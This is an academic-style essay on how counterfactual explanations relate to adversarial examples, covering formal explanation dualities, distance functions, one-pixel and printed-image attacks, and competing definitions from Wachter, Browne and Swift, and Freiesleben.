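Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that the 2019 theorem concerns reasons that hold for all inputs, and does not readily apply to the reasons for one decision. A sufficient reason for a single decision is a smallest set of features that guarantees the decision as long as they keep their present values. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change can flip the decision while everything else stays the same. In the French restaurant example, the customers and the wait together form the sufficient reason, and each alone is a contrastive explanation.

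Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations also determine each other. A hitting set of several sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. The sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and the reverse is also true. A set of features that missed one contrastive explanation entirely could not guarantee the decision, because all the features in that explanation would be free to change, and changing them could flip the decision. Raymond Reiter found the same pattern in the 1980s in the diagnosis of faulty systems.

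Huang and Marques-Silva include distance in their definitions by considering only inputs within a chosen radius of the original. A sufficient reason is then a smallest set of features that, when held fixed, rules out every adversarial example within that radius. A contrastive explanation exists exactly when an adversarial example does.

For example, the bank from the previous section scores applicants by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings. With straight-line distance, the explanations for refusing the applicant who has €10,000 of each are as follows.

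| Radius | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | none | the empty set |
| €7,000 | income and savings together | income; savings |
| €8,000 | savings | savings |
| €11,000 | income; savings | income and savings together |

The nearest approved form is just over €6,000 away, so at a radius of €5,000 there is no adversarial example and nothing needs to be held fixed. At €7,000, flipping the decision requires changing both features, so holding either one fixed prevents it. At €8,000 changing savings alone can flip the decision, and at €11,000 changing income alone can too. The reason for the refusal therefore depends on the radius, which the logic does not determine. The reason also doesn't change in an orderly way as the radius grows, since fixing income is enough at €7,000 but not at €8,000.

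The table also shows why contrastive explanations are not quite the same as adversarial examples. The nearest adversarial example changes both income and savings, even at a radius of €8,000, where the contrastive explanation contains only savings. The features that an adversarial example changes always include a contrastive explanation, but may include others. The match is closer if distance is measured by the number of features changed. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that a contrastive explanation with k features then corresponds to an adversarial example at distance k.

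A contrastive explanation is also less informative than an adversarial example, because it lists features without giving their new values. From it, the applicant learns that more savings could have changed the decision, but not how much more. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) write that explanations are "of no use to a human user" if they show only that some change exists. That is fair if the applicant wants to know what to do next, but it seems too harsh if they want to know whether age could have made the difference.

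### How large a model these methods handle

Huang and Marques-Silva use the link with adversarial examples to compute a sufficient reason. Their program goes through the features one at a time, freeing each one and checking whether an adversarial example exists within the radius. If one does, the program fixes the feature again; otherwise it leaves the feature free. The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. The check requires a verifier, a program that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists, because an ordinary attack can miss one. If the verifier runs out of time, the feature stays fixed, so the final set still guarantees the decision but may be larger than necessary.

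How hard this is depends mainly on the number of ReLUs in the network, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. Each ReLU can double the number of cases to check. Earlier exact methods could handle about 20. Huang and Marques-Silva explained decisions by aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300, though these have only five input features, so each explanation needed only five robustness checks. Explaining a decision is now about as hard as checking its robustness once for every feature, as *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes, but the resulting guarantee holds only within the radius.

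An image has hundreds or thousands of features, so later work has tried to ask fewer questions or answer them faster. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, used 30 processors to answer questions in parallel. This took about 16 minutes per explanation on the largest of their five networks, where a search that asked one question at a time had found no explanation in four hours. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, start with a simplified network and restore detail where necessary. This cut computing time by 36 to 56 per cent on three sets of images.

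The largest network in this line of work with published details has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, which makes it thousands of times smaller than a large language model. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, first tried the usual method on it. For handwritten digits, this took about four hours per image and produced sets averaging 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier had timed out on all of these pixels, so any of them might have been unnecessary. They then changed the method so that undecided pixels stay free while the program tests the rest, which gives the verifier more pixels to alter when it searches for an image that flips the network's answer. The new method took 74 minutes and confirmed 207 pixels as important, with 249 still undecided. These figures are averages over three images. Current methods still can't produce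 sets that are provably free of unnecessary pixels for networks with more than about 60 ReLUs. De Palma and his colleagues call the altered images that the verifier finds "counterfactuals", although the verifier looks for them with standard adversarial attacks.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact verification with quick bounds on the network's output, which make it possible to discard many pixels at once. The method produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network. The remaining pixels guarantee the prediction, but they are a minimal set only as judged by the bounds, so exact verification might remove more.

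A person learns very little from a guaranteed explanation that consists of more than half the pixels in an image. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore apply the same duality to concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", which they erase from the network's internal representation of an image. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the network to answer "ship". Such an explanation is much easier to understand than a set of pixels, but its guarantee depends on how cleanly one can erase a concept, and erasing one concept may disturb others.

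### Can flip, or must flip

A contrastive explanation requires only one input that flips the decision, but Lewis's account of counterfactuals requires the outcome to hold in all the closest worlds where the condition holds. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) propose a kind of explanation that guarantees the flip. It specifies which values to change and which to keep, and the flip then occurs whatever values the other features take. In the French restaurant example, the explanation could be that if the restaurant had been full and the prices still this high, the advice would have been not to wait, whatever the day. This is one of the 2019 counterexamples, divided into the part that changes and the part that stays. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, such explanations generally changed no more features than the single counterfactuals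 returned by popular methods.

The values that stay the same are an essential part of the explanation. One of Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility theorems shows that no method can always give an answer, name only values that the input lacks, and guarantee a different decision wherever those values occur. Suppose a model accepts a form if exactly one of two boxes is ticked, and someone has ticked neither. Ticking the first box works only if the second stays empty, and a method that names only new values can't include that condition because the second box is already empty.

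Existing methods do not provide the guarantee. Amgoud and Cooper use nine axioms to sort explainers into five families, and find that nearly all current counterfactual explainers belong to the same one. Its two defining axioms require that an explanation name only new values and that putting those values into the given input change the decision. A program that attacks an image classifier and reports the pixels it changed satisfies both, so it also counts as a counterfactual explainer under these axioms.

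### What the proofs leave out

That result reflects the choice of axioms as much as the nature of attacks. None of the nine axioms concerns whether the new decision is correct, whether the altered input could occur, or what it would be used for. The same is true of the duality theorems, which define an adversarial example as any input that is close enough to the original and gets a different output. This definition doesn't use the true label, so the restaurant model has adversarial examples even if all its advice is good.

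Of these omissions, realism is the easiest to repair. Izza and Marques-Silva allow a constraint on which inputs count. The duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations still holds under this constraint, because the same argument works if we ignore every input that breaks it, but the 2019 theorem no longer holds. Suppose a bank's model approves every nineteen-year-old and refuses every applicant with three degrees. No model can do this if every combination of values counts as an input, because a nineteen-year-old with three degrees would have to get both answers. But if we exclude such applicants as unrealistic, being nineteen is a sufficient reason for approval and having three degrees is a counterexample to approval, yet the two share no feature on which they could conflict.

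## The view that the difference lies in distance and meaning

Wachter and colleagues saw that the search they used to explain decisions could also produce adversarial images. They didn't think such images were good explanations, because the standard attacks use unsuitable distance functions, most of which favour small changes to many variables over larger changes to a few. The altered images also seemed to them to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and so not to describe a possible world the way a counterfactual should.

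Three years later, Browne and Swift rejected both reasons and proposed another. They consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, but in their view, changing features to flip a decision explains it only if those features mean something to the person receiving the explanation.

### One refusal, four distances

The bank that scores applicants by f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 gives a score of −3 to an applicant with €10,000 of income and €10,000 of savings, x = (1, 1). A change (r₁, r₂) therefore brings this applicant to the decision boundary if 3r₁ + 4r₂ = 3. Infinitely many changes satisfy this equation, and which of them is smallest depends on the distance function.

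| Distance function | Size of an increase (r₁, r₂) | Smallest change | What the applicant hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | r₁ + r₂ | (0, 0.75) | €7,500 more savings |
| Sum weighted by spread | r₁/2 + r₂/1 | (1, 0) | €10,000 more income |
| Straight line | √(r₁² + r₂²) | (0.36, 0.48) | €3,600 more income and €4,800 more savings |
| Largest single change | the larger of r₁ and r₂ | (0.43, 0.43) | about €4,300 more of each |

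The plain sum counts a euro of income and a euro of savings equally. Savings have the larger weight in the score, so the whole change goes to savings, which rise by 3/4 = 0.75. The second row is for applicants whose incomes have a spread of 2 and whose savings have a spread of 1. A unit of distance then adds 6 points to the score through income but only 4 through savings, so the whole change goes to income. Under the last distance, once income has risen by some amount, raising savings by the same amount adds nothing to the size of the change, so both rise by 3/7.

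All four statements are true of the same model and the same applicant. The first two are also sparse. *FCx* (2026) defines sparsity as the number of features changed. The method it describes for generating counterfactuals is designed to keep that number low, to make the explanation easier to interpret. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) separates sparsity from distance, which measures how much the features change. Saving €7,500 more and earning €10,000 more are equally sparse but differ in size.

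Wachter and colleagues recommend the weighted sum. They measure a feature's spread by its median absolute deviation, the typical gap between one person's value and the middle value, because a few extreme cases hardly affect it. They compared three distances on their network for predicting law students' grades, using each to find changes that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. The results for two students, with race unchanged, were as follows.

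| Distance function | Student with grade average 3.1, exam score 39.0 | Student with grade average 2.7, exam score 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, unweighted | 1.5 and 38.4 | 8.4 and 20.6 |
| Straight line, weighted by spread | 3.0 and 34.0 | 2.9 and 34.1 |
| Sum, weighted by spread | 3.1 and 34.0 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is impossible on a scale that normally stops at 4. The unweighted distance produces this value because it treats a point of grade average as equal to a point on the exam, where scores vary far more. Weighting the distance corrects this, and summing the weighted differences leaves the grade average unchanged, so the student has only the exam score to consider.

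By contrast, someone who wants to hide a change should alter everything a little, because a single large alteration is easy to notice. Freiesleben lists the last two distances in the bank's table as common choices for attacks, though some attackers also use sparse ones. Spreading the change helps a great deal on a photograph but little on a form with two entries, where each entry still moves by 0.43.

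### From ten inputs to 150,528

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that small changes add up across inputs in a linear model. Suppose the weights average 0.1 in size and every input changes by 0.05. With 10 inputs, the score shifts by at most 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 inputs, so its score can shift by up to about 753.

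The same arithmetic shows why a search on photographs tends towards invisible changes. To raise the score by 3, a single input with a weight of 0.1 would have to change by 30, which is impossible if brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the change were spread over ten such inputs, each would still have to change by 3. If it were spread over the whole photograph, each input would have to change by only 0.0002, about a twentieth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Changing every twentieth input by one such step would therefore be enough.

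The score shifts by these totals only if every change pushes it the same way. If the directions were random, the changes of 0.05 would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 2 rather than 753. The comparison also assumes that weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows, whereas models with more inputs usually have smaller weights. But even with weights a hundred times smaller, the photograph's score could shift by 7.5.

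Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99 per cent. The model has no hidden layers, and anyone can inspect all its weights. The pattern of changes follows directly from those weights, yet to people it looks unrelated to 3s and 7s. A counterfactual can therefore be unreadable even when the model is as simple as the bank's.

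Another reason, according to Freiesleben, is that if we search close to a photograph for an input in another class, we will probably find one in a region with no training data, where the model's output is unreliable. This is because training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, there are few classes, and training images from different classes lie far apart.

Freiesleben thinks tables differ from images partly because models of tabular data tend to extrapolate better and designers can more easily build in what they know. The features in a table also depend on each other in simpler ways. Raising the income on a form may upset its relation to the tax paid, but adding noise to a photograph upsets thousands of relations between neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar colours. Sparse distances help to keep such relations intact, and many counterfactual methods add constraints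 that keep the result near real cases. This account is plausible but not based on measurements, and Freiesleben leaves it as an empirical question whether better distances would make image searches return fewer errors.

### One pixel and a printed page

Browne and Swift agree that changes spread over many features make poor explanations, because people expect an explanation to be selective, but they deny that sparsity is enough. Their evidence is the attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which changes a single pixel by as much as necessary. The attack starts with 400 random guesses at a position and a colour. It combines them into 400 new guesses, keeps the better of each old and new pair, and repeats this up to 100 times. It needs only the network's output probabilities.

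Browne and Swift write that one pixel is enough "in the majority of cases", but this is true of only one of the datasets. The attack succeeded on 64 to 73 per cent of images, depending on the network, in a version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, with extra noise and distortions. It succeeded on 23 to 35 per cent of images in the original CIFAR-10 and on 16 per cent of larger photographs from ImageNet.

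Their argument still holds after this correction, because one good case is enough to show that a sparse change may explain nothing. Su and colleagues found a photograph of a dog for which changing one pixel could make a network choose any of the nine other classes. "If this pixel had been another colour, the answer would have been 'truck'" is true and short, but a viewer learns nothing from it about what makes a dog look like a truck. The change isn't hidden either, since the successful attacks shifted the pixel's colour values by about half their range on average.

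One-pixel attacks also show that the adding up of many small changes can't be the only reason an image's classification is so easy to flip. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) discusses a second cause, exploding gradients, in which each layer of a network magnifies the change it receives from the previous layer. A change that doubles at each of sixteen layers ends up 65,536 times larger.

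Browne and Swift answer the second reason, that adversarial images are not possible worlds, by pointing out that manipulated images are already part of our world. They add that some adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and gave the new photographs to the network. The table shows how many of the successful attacks stopped working after this process.

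| Method of attack | Pixels change by up to 16 out of 255 | Pixels change by up to 2 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5% | 61.1% |
| Many small steps | 40.4% | 71.7% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 72.2% | 82.1% |

With the one-step method and the larger change, the network still misclassified about two thirds of the photographs of altered images, though it also misclassified a fifth of the photographs of unaltered ones. The subtler attacks mostly failed. This weakens the reply, because the supposed equivalence is between counterfactuals and the smallest changes that flip the output, and printing is most likely to undo those changes.

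Attackers can get round this. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment and again found that printing destroyed ordinary attacks. But when attackers allowed for the effects of printing and photographing in choosing the change, they often reduced the network's accuracy to zero, with changes of no more than 16 out of 255.

Wachter and her co-authors doubted that adversarial images resemble real ones. Printing the images doesn't settle that, because a printer can reproduce television static as readily as a photograph. Browne and Swift concede that such finely tuned noise is unlikely to arise by chance. They argue more persuasively that someone may plant it deliberately, which is a good reason to worry about security but is less relevant to a person who wants to know why a network misread an ordinary photograph.

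### Features that mean something

Browne and Swift themselves hold that "there can be no explanation without semantics", where semantics means the relation between a sign and what it stands for. An income figure stands for something the applicant knows about, but the redness of one pixel in a picture of a building doesn't stand for anything a person would consider relevant to whether the picture shows a building.

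Suppose the bank stored its forms with the two columns labelled only A and B. A search using the plain sum would find that the application would have succeeded if B had been 1.75 instead of 1. The advice to save €7,500 more describes the same point, found with the same model and distance. But the result explains nothing to the applicant until someone says what B is. The example supports Browne and Swift, since the mathematics stays the same when the bank reveals the labels.

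A feature can be meaningful without being a good reason. In Browne and Swift's example, a counterfactual that identifies race as the deciding factor in a hiring decision explains the decision but also gives grounds for disregarding it. Some later writers build meaning into the definition of a counterfactual. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) requires a counterfactual to differ from the original in a few "semantically meaningful human defined concepts" or data points. An example is changing "He is a nurse" to "She is a nurse" to see what a language model associates with each.

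Freiesleben objects that if the meaning of the inputs made the difference, people attacking models of tabular data could use the existing counterfactual methods. Instead, they have developed their own, such as attacks that alter features experts consider irrelevant. This is weak evidence, however, since attackers may have developed separate methods only because they have different aims.

Freiesleben's loan applicant who claims two extra pets is a harder case. Everyone understands what a pet is, but the change is still a trick. Browne and Swift could answer that the change also explains the refusal, because it reveals that the bank's model uses the number of pets. If so, one change can be both an explanation and an attack. Their condition would then separate changes that explain a decision from changes that don't, but it wouldn't identify which ones are attacks.

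### Image changes that people can read

Freiesleben also objects that some image counterfactuals are readable even though no one gave the program any concepts. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) produced such images by searching directly over pixels, but only on robust models. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues used the same approach to turn a cougar into a cheetah. When they ran their search on an ordinary network, the network became highly confident in the new class, although the search had added no visible feature of that class. A suitable distance is therefore not enough to make a counterfactual readable.

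Distance still matters among robust models. Boreiko and colleagues measured it by raising the size of each pixel's change to a power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. This gives the sum of the changes when p = 1 and the straight-line distance when p = 2. They asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge counterfactuals for 94 images.

| Distance | Realistic | Adds meaningful features of the new class | Subtle but understandable |
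|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| p = 1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| p = 2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The plain sum, which suits loan forms, did worst here. Using it gave isolated pixels unnatural colours, while using the straight-line distance altered the background as well as the animal. The plain sum probably did worst because it favours changes to few pixels, and even one spot on a cheetah covers many. A change that a person would describe in two words is therefore far from sparse when counted in pixels.

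These images refute part of the semantic view. Browne and Swift thought that networks working on raw pixels would remain unexplained unless someone could extract meanings from their hidden layers. With a robust model, this is unnecessary. But the images fit the view's central claim that a change that flips a model's output explains that output only if people can make sense of the change, since viewers recognise and name the spots themselves.

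Ordinary networks are less cooperative, even with a distance designed for the purpose. Elliott and colleagues, one of whom, Chris Russell, was also a co-author of the 2017 proposal, added a penalty for changing the responses of the network's own inner layers. The program then minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · (change in the inner layers) + λ · (change in the pixels),

where M is the margin by which the original class leads, T is a target below zero, and both changes are squared straight-line distances. The alterations remained invisible but moved onto the object, for example onto a butterfly rather than the flowers around it.

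To test this, they drew a box around the most heavily altered area and counted an error if this box overlapped too little with one marking the object. Plain adversarial changes had an error rate of 46 per cent. The penalty cut it to 43, and a variant to 41. Grad-CAM, a standard method for showing which parts of an image matter to a network, had an error rate of 48 per cent. Plain adversarial changes therefore located objects about as well as an established method of explanation, and the new distance improved on them only modestly. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya, 2021) used a measure of how similar two images look and also found that the changes moved to the regions that mattered for the classification.

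Knowing where a network is sensitive is useful, but it doesn't tell us what would have to be different there. Freiesleben gives a reason to doubt that any distance measure could tell us this on its own. If two images look almost identical, a measure that matches human judgement must give them a small distance, so a search for the nearest image that the network classifies differently will still return one with an invisible change.

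### Searching over concepts

Browne and Swift recommended searching over a network's hidden features instead of the image's pixels. In their imagined example, the network labelled an image "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32. At 0.87, the label would have been "car". They admitted that the example was contrived, because few neurons have such a clear meaning. One neuron that researchers had examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

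Recent work mostly looks for directions, which are combinations of many neurons. Canizales and colleagues assume that networks represent concepts this way, which makes it possible to measure how strongly a concept is present in an image. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses such directions to produce something close to the hubcap sentence. A network labelled a photograph "driveway" with 69 per cent confidence. Removing "road" from its internal representation left the label unchanged, but adding "building" in its place changed the label to an outdoor apartment building, with 22 per cent confidence. Replacing the building in the photograph with an airplane gave "runway", with 57 per cent. Both answers make sense, though the network's confidence in the first was low and the demonstration covers only one image.

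A model can have a direction that represents a concept without using it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a test for this. The experimenters show a vision-language model the flag of Canada and ask it to name the country's capital. They then replace the "Canada" component of its hidden state with the "Australia" component and run the later layers. The answer should change if the model uses the concept to compute it, and stay the same otherwise.

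*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), a preliminary study of chest X-rays, finds a direction for a condition such as an enlarged heart and moves an image along it to exaggerate or reduce the signs. The direction comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, so these pictures too can show what the condition looks like without showing what a diagnostic classifier responds to.

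Researchers can also name the changed features after the search. Goldwasser and Hooker first find an image that flips the output, then use a separate set of image descriptors to measure which described features changed. This makes the change easier to report, but a faint change doesn't become meaningful just because it has been described. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), two earlier methods for generating counterfactual faces, DiME and ACE, still flip the output for most images through faint, low-contrast changes.

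A sparse distance would still be needed even if the features had clear meanings. Suppose a network's last hidden layer had 4,096 neurons, each with an obvious meaning, and the weights again averaged 0.1. Changing every activation by 0.05 could shift the score by about 20. The explanation would list 4,096 slight changes, such as a little more hubcap and a little less window, which is too many for anyone to use.

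For this reason, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual ideally modify only one concept, but changing one concept is sometimes not enough. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* includes a classifier that relied on two cues at once. When only one cue changed, the other still indicated the original class, and the output flipped about half the time.

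## The view that an adversarial example must be an error

Freiesleben thinks adversarial examples differ from counterfactuals because the model must get an adversarial example wrong, but can get a counterfactual right or wrong. In Freiesleben's loan example, a bank that approves an applicant because of two pets they don't own has made a mistake. If it approves them because they earn more and have paid off a debt, it has probably decided correctly.

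Freiesleben doesn't use the distance function to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, because the best function depends on what someone wants to do with the change to the input. A definition should be "universal, objective, and independent of the agent's intentions", and whether a model has made an error seems to meet that standard.

### A classifier that makes no mistakes

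The main argument concerns an imaginary image classifier.

1. The classifier gives the right answer for every input that has a true label.
2. It still sorts images into more than one class, so every image of a 3 has a nearest image that it classifies differently, perhaps a 9 that looks much like the 3. That image is a counterfactual.
3. An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong.
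4. This classifier gets nothing wrong, so it has no adversarial examples.
5. Therefore counterfactuals and adversarial examples are not the same thing.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Freiesleben defends it by saying that nobody would call an altered input adversarial if the model classified it correctly, because it would be useless for an attack. Browne and Swift have to deny this. On their definition, the 9 is an adversarial example simply because it is the nearest image in another class. The argument therefore won't persuade anyone who already accepts their definition, but it does show that such a person must also accept that even a faultless classifier has adversarial examples, and that the only way to get rid of them all is to give every image the same label.

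If adversarial examples are errors, a classifier has to be perfect, or very nearly so, to avoid them. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved this for inputs of yes-or-no features, with every combination equally likely. If there are 10,000 features and a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, changing about 117 features is enough to reach an error from half of all inputs, and changing about 234 is enough from 99 per cent of them. This holds for any classifier and any task. The numbers don't apply to photographs, because photographs are not spread evenly over all possible images.

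Browne and Swift could reply that they were comparing methods, not labels. The search doesn't use the true label, so it returns the same point whatever people call it. Freiesleben answers that one method can find two different things, just as solving for where the slope is zero finds both the tops of hills and the bottoms of valleys.

This is a good reply, but people who want a peak normally check that they haven't found a valley, while attackers rarely make a similar check for error. Freiesleben concedes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations* that methods for making adversarial examples don't guarantee an error, and that in image classification they mostly produce one by accident. Error is therefore a test of whether an attack succeeded, and the identity view is still correct about what the programs compute.

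### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben builds the definitions up in steps. Take a model and an original input x.

- An alternative to x is any input that the model classifies differently from x.
- An ε-alternative is an alternative less than some chosen distance ε from x.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial example is an ε-alternative that has a true label and to which the model gives a different one.

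An adversarial example must therefore be an error, which a counterfactual need not be. It also need only be near, whereas a counterfactual must be the nearest alternative or tied for nearest.

The bank that scores applicants by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 shows that one of these conditions can hold without another. Suppose the bank approves scores of 0 or more, and applicants repay if their income and savings total at least €28,000. The applicant with €10,000 of each would not repay, so the bank is right to refuse them. Let ε be €10,000, measured as straight-line distance.

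| Altered form | Distance | Bank's decision | Would such an applicant repay? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €13,600 income, €14,800 savings | €6,000 | approve | yes | counterfactual only |
| €10,000 income, €17,800 savings | €7,800 | approve | no | adversarial example only |
| €19,000 income, €10,000 savings | €9,000 | refuse | yes | neither |

Neither class contains the other, but they can overlap. If applicants needed €30,000 in total to repay, the form in the first row would be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. *Counterfactual Training* nevertheless cites Freiesleben as showing that adversarial examples are a subset of counterfactuals. Freiesleben warns against that conclusion when setting out the definitions, but later calls adversarial examples "special cases of (more distal) misclassified counterfactuals". Under those definitions, an alternative further away than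 the nearest one is not a counterfactual.

### Why a counterfactual should be the nearest

Freiesleben requires the nearest alternative because one further away may include changes that made no difference. Suppose the bank's form also records gender, which the score ignores. A woman who was refused would be approved with €3,600 more income and €4,800 more savings. She would also be approved if the form showed those increases and listed her as a man. If the bank gave her this second form as its explanation, she would conclude that her gender had counted against her. The nearest approved form keeps her gender the same, because changing it adds to the distance without raising the score.

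This works only if the distance function counts every change. If it measures only the largest single change, the nearest approved form raises income and savings by about €4,300 each. If the form also recorded rent, and the score didn't depend on it, the rent could change by up to €4,300 without adding to the distance. A form with this irrelevant change would tie for nearest, so a nearest form could still mislead the applicant.

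Many methods in use don't return the nearest alternative. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, describe DiCE, which offers several counterfactuals and rewards variety among them, since people differ in what they find easy to change. *Counterfactual Training* uses methods that accept a larger change if the result is more realistic or fits better with what the model has learned. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, make "loose" counterfactuals of texts because they find that minimal edits produce simplistic changes.

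Even someone who wants the nearest alternative may want it in a particular class. Freiesleben imagines a poor loan applicant who hopes to become a premium client with better terms. The nearest application that would achieve this is further from the original than the nearest one that would get an ordinary loan, so by the definition it is only a "targeted" counterfactual, not a counterfactual.

Freiesleben regards closeness as the less important of the two conditions and accepts that a more distant alternative may still be a useful explanation. But without the closeness condition, any alternative can be a counterfactual, so every adversarial example is one, and *Counterfactual Training* is right to call adversarial examples a subset of counterfactuals. The perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals that are not adversarial examples, so the error condition alone can separate the two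 concepts.

### Wrong compared with what

Diochnos and colleagues had argued before Freiesleben that adversarial examples should be errors. They found three definitions in use. Under "prediction change", as in DeepFool, the model's output on the altered input must differ from its output on the original. Under "corrupted instance", as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, it must differ from the original input's true label. Under "error region", the definition they favour, it must differ from the altered input's true label. Freiesleben requires both a prediction change and an error on the altered input.

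The table applies these definitions to five cases. In each case, the altered input is near enough to the original, and the model got the original right unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Freiesleben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 redrawn as a 9; the output changes to 9 | yes | yes | no | no |
| A film review with two words replaced by synonyms; the output flips | yes | yes | yes | yes |
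| A 3 that the model took for an 8; faint noise changes the output to 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| A 3 redrawn as a 5; the output stays 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| A false salary on a loan form; the bank approves | yes | yes | no | no |

Diochnos and colleagues note that the definitions agree if the model classified the original correctly and the change was too small to alter the true label. Faint noise on a correctly classified photograph meets both conditions, which probably explains why people who attack image classifiers could ignore the true label for so long.

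*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) defines adversarial examples slightly differently from Freiesleben. It counts a change to an input as adversarial only if the model's output changes while a reference classifier, such as a person, keeps the original label. If someone redraws a 3 as a 5 and the model's output changes to 8, Freiesleben would call this an adversarial example, but under the paper's definition it is an ordinary misclassification of a 5.

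### Edited reviews and doubtful digits

The case for using error is strongest with text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, without any unnecessary changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. Swapping two words for synonyms would change just as many words, and the words in both edits are meaningful, so neither property explains why only the synonym swap looks like an attack when both flip a model's output. The true label explains it, because readers change their minds about the review after the first edit but not after the second. Kaushik and colleagues cite work in which synonym swaps were enough to break models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

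Some ambiguous inputs have no true label. If someone gradually redraws a 3 as a 9, people will disagree about what some of the intermediate drawings show. Freiesleben's perfect classifier can switch from 3 to 9 anywhere among those drawings, because it only has to be right where a true label exists. Its nearest counterfactual to the 3 is therefore likely to be an ambiguous drawing rather than the recognisable 9 of the original argument. The argument still holds, because an input with no true label can't be misclassified.

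Someone still has to decide when a true label exists. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked people to label altered digits and accepted a label if at least 70 per cent of them agreed. By that rule, an image that only 68 per cent of people call a 5 has no true label, so it can't be an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues also mention images designed to confuse people who have only a short time to look. Freiesleben's criterion therefore depends on whom we ask, how long they look and how many of them must agree, though not on what the attacker intends.

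Static, a grid of random pixels, is another awkward case because it has no true label. If a model classifies it as a gibbon, Freiesleben can't call it an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues put images that nobody can label into a "garbage class". If that class counted as a true label, a model that can only name animals would misclassify static whatever it answered.

### When the true label changes and the output does not

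The edited reviews often exposed a different failure, in which the edit changed readers' judgment of a review but not the model's output. Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on about 1,700 original reviews and tested them on the original and edited versions of other reviews.

| Model | Correct on original reviews | Correct on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 80.0% | 51.0% |
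| Small neural network (Bi-LSTM) | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | 87.4% | 82.2% |

The linear model must have labelled the original correctly and the edited version incorrectly for at least 29 per cent of the reviews (80 minus 51). Because there are only two labels and the editors had reversed the true one, the model gave both versions of these reviews the same label. It had learned to rely on words such as "romantic" and "horror", which editors generally leave in place because they don't make a review positive or negative. When Kaushik and colleagues added edited reviews to the training data, the model's accuracy on edited reviews rose to 87.3 per cent.

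Tramèr and colleagues call inputs like these invariance adversarial examples. In each, a small change has altered the input's true label but not the model's output. They turned one 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and models built to resist small changes still classified it as a 3. Their program makes such images automatically. It starts with a digit, finds the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for slight shifts and rotations, and copies over only part of the difference.

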